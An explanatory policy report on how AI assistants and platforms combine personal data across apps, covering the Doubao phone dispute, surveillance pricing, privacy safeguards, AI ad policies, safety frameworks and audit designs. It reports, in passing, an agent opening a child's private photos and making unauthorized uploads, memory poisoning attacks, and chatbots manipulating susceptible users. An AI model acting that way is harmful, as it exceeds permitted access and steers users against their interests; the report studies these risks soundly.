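A phone assistant that can read the screen can see data from different apps without the companies sharing it. In December 2025 ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with the Doubao assistant built into its operating system. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, explains that a system permission called INJECT_EVENTS let the assistant tap and swipe like a person. Because it could also access the screen, it could use other companies' apps without their cooperation. If Lin asked it to order dinner and message her sister, it could see both the order and the conversation.

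An industry expert cited by Sacks said that the phone sent screen images to ByteDance's servers for processing but did not store them there, and that the assistant remembered preferences only if users turned this on. Even so, a video circulated in which a user found their bank balance visible in Doubao on another device. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, warned that people who want convenience may give a single agent information that was once scattered across many apps.

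Within days, WeChat, Taobao, Alipay and several banking apps stopped working normally with the assistant. A WeChat representative said that WeChat had taken no specific action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls. ByteDance then stopped the assistant from operating some of these apps.

The second version, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale in September 2026 with a procedure for app developers to refuse automated operation. They could forbid all of it or only certain actions, such as taking screenshots, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026). For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only system apps, ByteDance's own apps and those whose developers had agreed. After that, it could gradually start operating any app whose developer had not refused. Critics objected that this treated silence as consent. 虎嗅网's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026) contrasts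 the procedure with a new financial industry standard, which ByteDance's own cloud company helped write and which forbids agents to read or operate financial apps without the institution's authorization.

By mid-October, 151 apps had refused, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026). Tencent, which owns WeChat, accounted for 65 of them and Alibaba for 23. The list also included banks, the three largest telecom operators and rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi. People could still use all these apps by hand.

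### Data protection or rivalry

The refusals protect both data and the companies' businesses. 央视新闻's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, gives both motives. Nobody has settled who is responsible if a compromised agent leaks data or makes a payment, and the apps do not want to hand their customer relationships to another company. If an assistant orders Lin's dinner directly, she doesn't see the ads and recommendations that earn the delivery app money.

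The banks have the clearest security case, because they need to know whether a customer or software is moving money. The large platforms have a longer record of rivalry. In 2020 Tencent blocked links from work apps owned by Alibaba and ByteDance, although those links did not involve an agent reading anyone's screen, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025).

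StepFun's STEPX Neo, a competing phone, uses only functions that apps choose to open to it and does not read screens. Alipay and the delivery company Meituan, which both refused Doubao, agreed to work with the Neo, according to 虎嗅网's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026). This suggests that they objected partly to uncontrolled access. But Meituan opened only its errand service, not food delivery. Commercial interests explain that choice better than privacy does, because a dinner order is hardly more sensitive than a pharmacy errand.

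Some legal scholars argue that the user's permission should be enough. Ge Jiangqiu of Fudan University, quoted in 闫's *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (2026), reasons that the agent only assists the user or acts for them, so the legal effects of its actions belong to the user. This argument is strong for Lin's own orders but weaker for her sister's messages, since her sister never agreed to let an agent read them. If agents need only the user's permission, a company such as ByteDance could also build a cross-domain profile without an agreement with the platforms that hold the records.

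The government has not clearly taken a side. In December 2025 a source denied media reports that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025). In May 2026 three agencies issued guidelines that promote AI agents but also call for safety and common standards. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named phone assistants as an example of such agents and listed privacy leaks and unauthorized actions among the risks. The second Doubao phone received network approval on September 1, according to TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026). In October an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the state broadcaster that ByteDance's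 procedure could not become an industry standard until regulators provided guidance.

The refusals keep Lin's WeChat messages away from ByteDance's assistant, but they don't stop Tencent from combining the metadata of those messages with her payments, or Alibaba from combining her purchases with her trips.

### Surveillance pricing in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on personal data like China's or the EU's. Debate there has centered on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set the price a particular customer sees. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, ordered eight companies that advise on or supply pricing technology to explain how their products work. They included Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and the consulting firm McKinsey.

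In January 2025 the FTC's staff published initial findings on tools that stores can use to personalize prices. The tools could draw on a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the items left in a shopping cart, and the companies studied had at least 250 clients. The staff used invented examples to protect business secrets, so the findings show what the tools can do but not how often stores charge individuals different prices or how much more anyone pays.

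In one of these examples, a store identifies a customer as a new parent and shows more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. Each thermometer could still have the same price for everyone. A recommender can therefore raise what people spend without personalizing prices, and a law that covers only prices would not apply.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by the National Retail Federation. A business whose algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The state attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Exceptions include insurers, many financial institutions and ride fares that use location only to calculate distance and time.

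Lin can't tell from the label which data the store used or whether she is paying more than other people. She might learn more by checking the price on a friend's phone. If nearly every store displayed the label, people might stop noticing it, as many do with cookie notices. A store could test this by comparing how often customers check other stores with and without the label.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 takes a different approach, restricting competitors' use of shared pricing algorithms to coordinate prices. Such coordination can harm customers even if the software has no information about them. Legislators in several states have also proposed banning surveillance pricing outright.

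### Instacart's price tests

In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, published an investigation of the grocery delivery company Instacart. They had 437 volunteers in four cities put the same groceries from the same stores into their online carts at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price for a product was up to 23% above the lowest.

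The investigation did not show that personal data determined who saw which price, though many people took this as an example of surveillance pricing. Instacart said it assigned shoppers to prices at random and did not use personal or demographic data. If its account is right, these were randomized experiments on how shoppers respond to prices, and New York's label would not have applied to them. Instacart ended the tests later that month.

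Random tests can still be a step toward personalized prices, because they reveal how demand changes. Suppose a carton of eggs costs a store $3.00, and the store tests prices of $4.00 and $4.80 on two equally large groups of shoppers:

| Group | Buy at $4.00 | Buy at $4.80 | Profit per 100 shoppers at $4.00 | Profit per 100 shoppers at $4.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely compare prices | 95% | 95% | $95 | $171 |
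| Often compare prices | 85% | 45% | $85 | $81 |
| Average | 90% | 70% | $90 | $126 |

With a single price, the store earns most by charging everyone $4.80. If personal data let it tell the groups apart, it would charge $4.80 to shoppers who rarely compare prices and $4.00 to the others, for an average profit of $128. That is only $2 more, and half of the shoppers would pay less. But if the store had been charging everyone $4.00, it would use the same data to raise the price for the half who rarely compare prices. Whether personalized pricing hurts customers therefore depends partly on what the store would otherwise charge.

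### What each approach controls

| Rules | Combining records | Recommendations and persuasion | Prices | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese data protection law and 2022 regulation | Requires a legal ground | Users can opt out; no inducing addiction or overspending | No unreasonable differences | Companies explain how recommendations work |
| Chinese pricing rules | Not their main subject | Paid rankings need a label | No hidden differences based on habits or willingness to pay | Sellers display the rules behind different prices |
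| Chinese rules on human-like AI | Limits on sharing conversations | No emotional manipulation | Not covered | Users learn that they are talking to AI |
| New York's pricing law | Not covered | Not covered | Personalized prices remain legal in general | Sellers label personalized prices |

The two countries' rules leave companies different ways to influence Lin. In New York, a store could use her combined records to decide which hotel to show first, without a label saying so, as long as it charged everyone the same price. In China, she could turn off personalized recommendations if she found the switch, but a company with a legal basis could keep combining her records.

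Price differences are the easiest of these practices for outsiders to check, because volunteers can compare the prices they see, as they did in the Instacart investigation. To find out whether personal data caused the differences, investigators could create matched accounts, give half a history of expensive purchases and compare the prices each half sees over several weeks. They could run a similar test for recommendations, but it would need to compare the whole list of products, since two shoppers who see the same price for each product can still pay very different amounts if they are shown different products.

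## Safeguards built into platforms and assistants

Companies can build limits on profiling and steering into their products, whether or not a law requires them. Some limits keep a company from joining records, while others restrict how it may use a profile it already has. Neither kind works reliably without a way to check for steering.

### Keeping records apart

A company can keep each service's records in a separate store, with a different customer number in each, so that nobody can look up Lin's dinners from her train tickets. But separation removes little information when domains overlap. If the company seals off Lin's delivery records, it can still see many of her dinners in her payments.

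Separate customer numbers also won't stop a company that wants to rejoin the records, because it can match events that appear in both sets, such as a dinner order and the payment for it.

Purpose-bound access lets staff and software read a record only for a stated reason. The fraud team, for example, might see payments that the marketing team cannot. These rules usually restrict access by category of data, but data in one category can be used to infer facts in another. In the Alipay study, mini-app use and taps revealed whether some users owned property. Ant's user embeddings make the problem worse, because each one draws on six kinds of record. A useful rule would have to cover the embeddings as well as the raw data.

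Keeping records for less time gives a model less to learn from, but halving the histories in the Alipay study reduced accuracy by only about 5%. The Wayfair study's estimates suggest that shoppers may lose more. The company also has to delete whatever it derived from the records. If an assistant reads that Lin's sister is ill and writes a note about it, deleting the original message leaves the note in place.

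With on-device processing, Lin's phone would keep her records and choose among offers itself. Google's abandoned Privacy Sandbox worked partly this way, and its poor results for publishers suggest why companies might resist. On-device processing restricts who can read the profile, but the software could still time a loan offer for an evening when Lin's balance is low. Outsiders would also find that software harder to inspect than software on a server.

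An assistant can also divide its memory by task, so that what Lin says while looking for a therapist does not affect her shopping. ChatGPT and Claude both offer projects that can keep their own memory. The sycophancy experiments support this indirectly. A user's own profile made models more agreeable while a stranger's had little effect, but the experiments did not compare divided with undivided memory. Dividing memory can also keep out useful facts, such as Lin's need for step-free access when the assistant books her hotels. The assistant could ask before carrying a fact from one task to another, although people may start approving such requests without reading them.

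### What users of Muse, Dots and the Qwen app can control

Muse shows users their profiles unusually clearly and lets them control which apps it can access and what it remembers. People who appear in those profiles but don't use Muse have no comparable control.

Cross (2026) argues in *Meta's Muse AI Profiles Users and Non-Users Hourly* that sharing anonymized lessons across the system contradicts Meta's claim that each agent is isolated on its own virtual computer. However, Meta's statement to TIME ruled out only direct sharing between users' machines. Either way, one agent can read both Lin's email and her bank records, because the isolation only separates her from other users.

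Combining everything in one place also creates a security risk. Cross points to memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information for an agent to remember. A planted note that Lin trusts a certain shop could influence purchases long after the attack.

*Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse launched without its strongest privacy protection, a confidential virtual machine that Meta planned to add later in 2026. Such machines generally keep data encrypted while a program is using it, so that even the company running the server cannot read it. Chen also reports that internal tests before launch found unauthorized uploads and a case in which Muse opened a child's private iCloud photos. A confidential virtual machine would not prevent the second problem, because the agent itself opened the photos.

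OpenAI's Dots start from ChatGPT's memory of the user rather than a separate memory for each task. Users choose which accounts to connect. For the Qwen app, the clearest controls come from Chinese law, which lets people refuse personalized recommendations and request copies or deletion of their data. It is unclear whether users can let the app remember their food orders but not their trips.

### Keeping sponsors out of the answers

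The e-book experiments are good evidence for keeping sponsors out of an assistant's instructions. Telling the model to promote a book had a far larger effect than listing it first, so banning such instructions would have prevented most of the steering. Labels had little clear effect.

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and appear apart from them with a label. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

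OpenAI still uses the profile to help choose ads, matching them to the current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Users can turn off personalization, stop ads from drawing on past chats and memory, and delete their ad data. The ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, so subscribers to the more expensive plans that include Dots should not see them.

OpenAI reports that the ads did not affect its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Neither result shows that the answers are independent, because most people in the e-book experiments did not notice the assistant's bias. An outside tester could ask the same questions on plans with and without ads, before and after a company starts advertising, and count how often ChatGPT recommends that company's products.

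Even with a ban on sponsors' instructions, an assistant trained on sales or clicks may learn to favor certain products. The ban therefore needs to cover training objectives too. For recommenders, one option is a penalty for shifting users' preferences, though in simulations it reduced engagement by about 30%.

### Profiles and offers of credit or gambling

A company could refuse to use profiles to decide who receives offers of credit or gambling and when they receive them. The best argument for such a rule is Alipay's cash-loan test, in which better-timed calls led people to borrow more. Recommending hotels or novels carries less risk because a bad choice rarely leaves anyone in debt.

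However, the same records can protect people. A lender can use them to turn down someone who cannot repay, and a betting company can use them to stop sending offers to a customer whose losses are growing. A sensible rule would let companies use profiles to withhold offers but not to target people with them.

Companies could exploit that exception. Suppose a lender can reach a million people and 50,000 of them are especially likely to borrow on impulse. Withholding the offer from the other 950,000 is the same as targeting the 50,000. The rule would have to let the lender withhold offers only because of a risk to the customer, and an auditor would need to see the model's objective to check the lender's reason.

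### A duty of loyalty

Another approach is to change whose interests the company must serve. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating some digital companies as fiduciaries, which the law requires to act in someone else's interest. Doctors and lawyers, for example, owe their clients duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty because clients have to reveal sensitive facts and usually cannot judge the work for themselves. Balkin argued that users depend on digital companies in a similar way. Under such duties, a company that learned from Lin's records when she was short of money could not use this against her.

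Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of American companies already owe a duty to their shareholders. If a company earns its money by holding people's attention and selling ads, that duty conflicts every day with loyalty to its users. Khan and Pozen also found Balkin's proposed duty vague, since he did not want to ban targeted advertising, and feared that it would distract from the companies' market power.

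In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin answered that directors must pursue profit within the law. A duty to users would limit them just as labor and environmental laws do, and could make some ways of earning money illegal. He also saw the duty as an addition to competition and privacy law.

This answers the objection about shareholders well, but it does not remove the vagueness. A court would still have to decide whether offering Lin a fairly priced loan on a difficult evening betrays her or serves her.

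The proposal fits assistants better than social media feeds, because an assistant acts on the user's behalf. Human agents who buy things for a client already owe that client loyalty under common law. A company whose assistant earns commissions could start by charging every hotel the same amount per booking. This would remove the reason to favor one hotel over another, though the company would still earn more if Lin traveled more.

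### What the safety frameworks cover

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. These mostly concern severe harm, and their treatment of manipulation varies:

| Company | How its framework treats manipulation |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) | An exploratory threshold for models that could cause severe harm through manipulation |
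| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | A risk category without defined levels, which OpenAI prefers to handle by monitoring after release |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) | No threshold of its own, but a separate compliance framework assesses it |
| Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Not one of the three risk areas, though large-scale scams come under cybersecurity |

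A model reaches Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company also tracks lower levels of capability that could cause significant harm for chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned AI, but not for manipulation. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes parts of the update but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

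OpenAI's main safety framework has left out persuasion since 2025. The company reasoned that many persuasion risks need systemic or societal solutions and do not meet its definition of severe harm, an argument that thezvi quoted and found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. An AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) anonymously that it was reasonable to handle such risks through terms of service, partly because manipulation is hard to test before release.

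OpenAI's newer governance framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, covers manipulation. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns.

Anthropic's voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy covers manipulation under misaligned AI, where the company recommends that developers gather evidence that their models are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025.

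Meta's framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, catastrophic, not already possible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta leaves harms that build up gradually to its other safety processes. Steering people toward slightly worse purchases for years would therefore fall outside the framework, even though Meta makes both Muse and some of the world's largest recommenders.

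Steering in shopping fits all four poorly. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An assistant that cost 250 million people $4 each would cause the same total loss, but spread across 250 million separate purchases. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

Google DeepMind reported some of their study's results when it released Gemini 3 Pro, so companies can feasibly test for manipulation before release, though these tests took thousands of participants. But the model had no personal profile of the participants, and the researchers leave highly personalized techniques to future work. A test like this measures what a model can do in one conversation, not what it does after a company connects it to Lin's accounts and gives it a sales target. OpenAI is right that some risks appear only after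 release, so someone has to look for them then.

### Logs, objectives and outside auditors

Auditors who see only an assistant's conversations can miss steering, as the headphone simulation showed. They also need the system's instructions, the reward used to train it, and a log of what it could have shown each person but did not.

They need the right users too. Suppose an assistant manipulates only 2% of its users, like the chatbot that learned to target susceptible people. The chance that an audit of n randomly chosen users includes at least one of them is:

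1 − 0.98ⁿ

If 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, an audit of 149 randomly chosen users has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Invented test accounts might never reveal the manipulation, however many the auditor creates, if they lack the history that marks a person as susceptible. Auditors would therefore need real users' logs, which creates another privacy risk. To limit that risk, they could work inside the company's systems and take away only totals. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and gives approved researchers a route to their data.

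### An audit of cross-domain profiles

Logs reveal what a system did, but measuring its influence requires a comparison. Suppose a super-app already joins its users' travel, payment and food records, and its recommender tries to get people to book certain promoted hotels. An auditor randomly assigns users to three versions for two weeks. All three have the same goal, hotels and prices:

| Group | What the recommender can use | Assumed share who book a promoted hotel |
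|---|---|---|
| No profile | The current search | 8% |
| Single-domain profile | The search and travel records | 10% |
| Cross-domain profile | The search and travel, payment and food records | 11% |

The main comparison is between the last two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

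Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who book in the two groups. For 10% and 11%, the formula gives about 14,800 people per group, so the auditor could plan for 15,000, or 45,000 in all. Other comparisons need very different numbers:

| Comparison | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Bookings of 8% and 10% | 3,200 |
| Bookings of 10% and 11% | 14,800 |
| Bookings of 10% and 10.5% | 57,800 |
| Regretted bookings of 1.0% and 1.25% | 27,900 |

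The last row is a test for harm. It assumes that a tenth of the people who book with the single-domain version regret it a month later, so regretful bookers make up 1% of the group. If a quarter of the extra bookings from the cross-domain version end in regret, that share rises to 1.25%. Detecting this increase takes almost twice as many people as detecting the extra bookings, and even more if some ignore the follow-up survey. A large platform could find enough users in a day, but an outside researcher could not run the test without the platform's help.

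The auditor should have the company train a separate model for each group. If the company instead blanked out the payment and food records in the full model, that model might perform badly because it was trained to rely on them. The single-domain version would then look worse than it should, making the extra records seem more valuable than they are. The phone-game study shows this risk, since its model once did worse with some of the behavior records than with none.

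With 15,000 people per group, the 95% interval around the main difference would extend about 0.7 percentage points either way. If the two groups booked at the same rate, the auditor could conclude that the extra domains added less than about 0.7 points in this setting. The result might not apply to other products, or to an assistant that talks people into a purchase.

A small average effect could also hide a large effect on a few people. If 5% of users are short of money, each group has about 750 of them. That is enough to detect a rise in their booking rate from 10% to 15%, but not a much smaller rise.

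If the cross-domain group booked more, the audit would establish that joining the records increased the recommender's influence over bookings, but not whether the increase came from manipulation or better matching. To distinguish the two, the auditor would also have to examine regret, cancellations and total spending on travel, and check the logs to see what the recommender did differently.

### Ethical limits on the audit

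The audit is easiest to justify on a platform that already combines its users' records, because two of the three groups then get less profiling than usual. On a platform that keeps those records separate, the auditor would have to create new profiles and should use only volunteers who agree to be profiled. Volunteers may trust the company more than other people do, so its influence on them may not be typical.

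The offers should also be reversible, such as hotel rooms with free cancellation. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements, worked under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics, and quizzed participants to check that they understood the explanation given afterward. An audit with real hotels could add a refund for anyone who regrets a booking and a rule to stop early if one group reports far more regret than the others.

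These precautions rule out the most worrying test, which would use joined records to push loans or bets on people already in trouble. If a company already uses profiles to time its loan offers, an auditor could instead have it send the same offers at random times to some randomly chosen customers, then compare their borrowing and late payments over the following year with those of customers whose offers are still timed by profile. Some people might miss a loan that would have helped them, but nobody would face more pressure than before.
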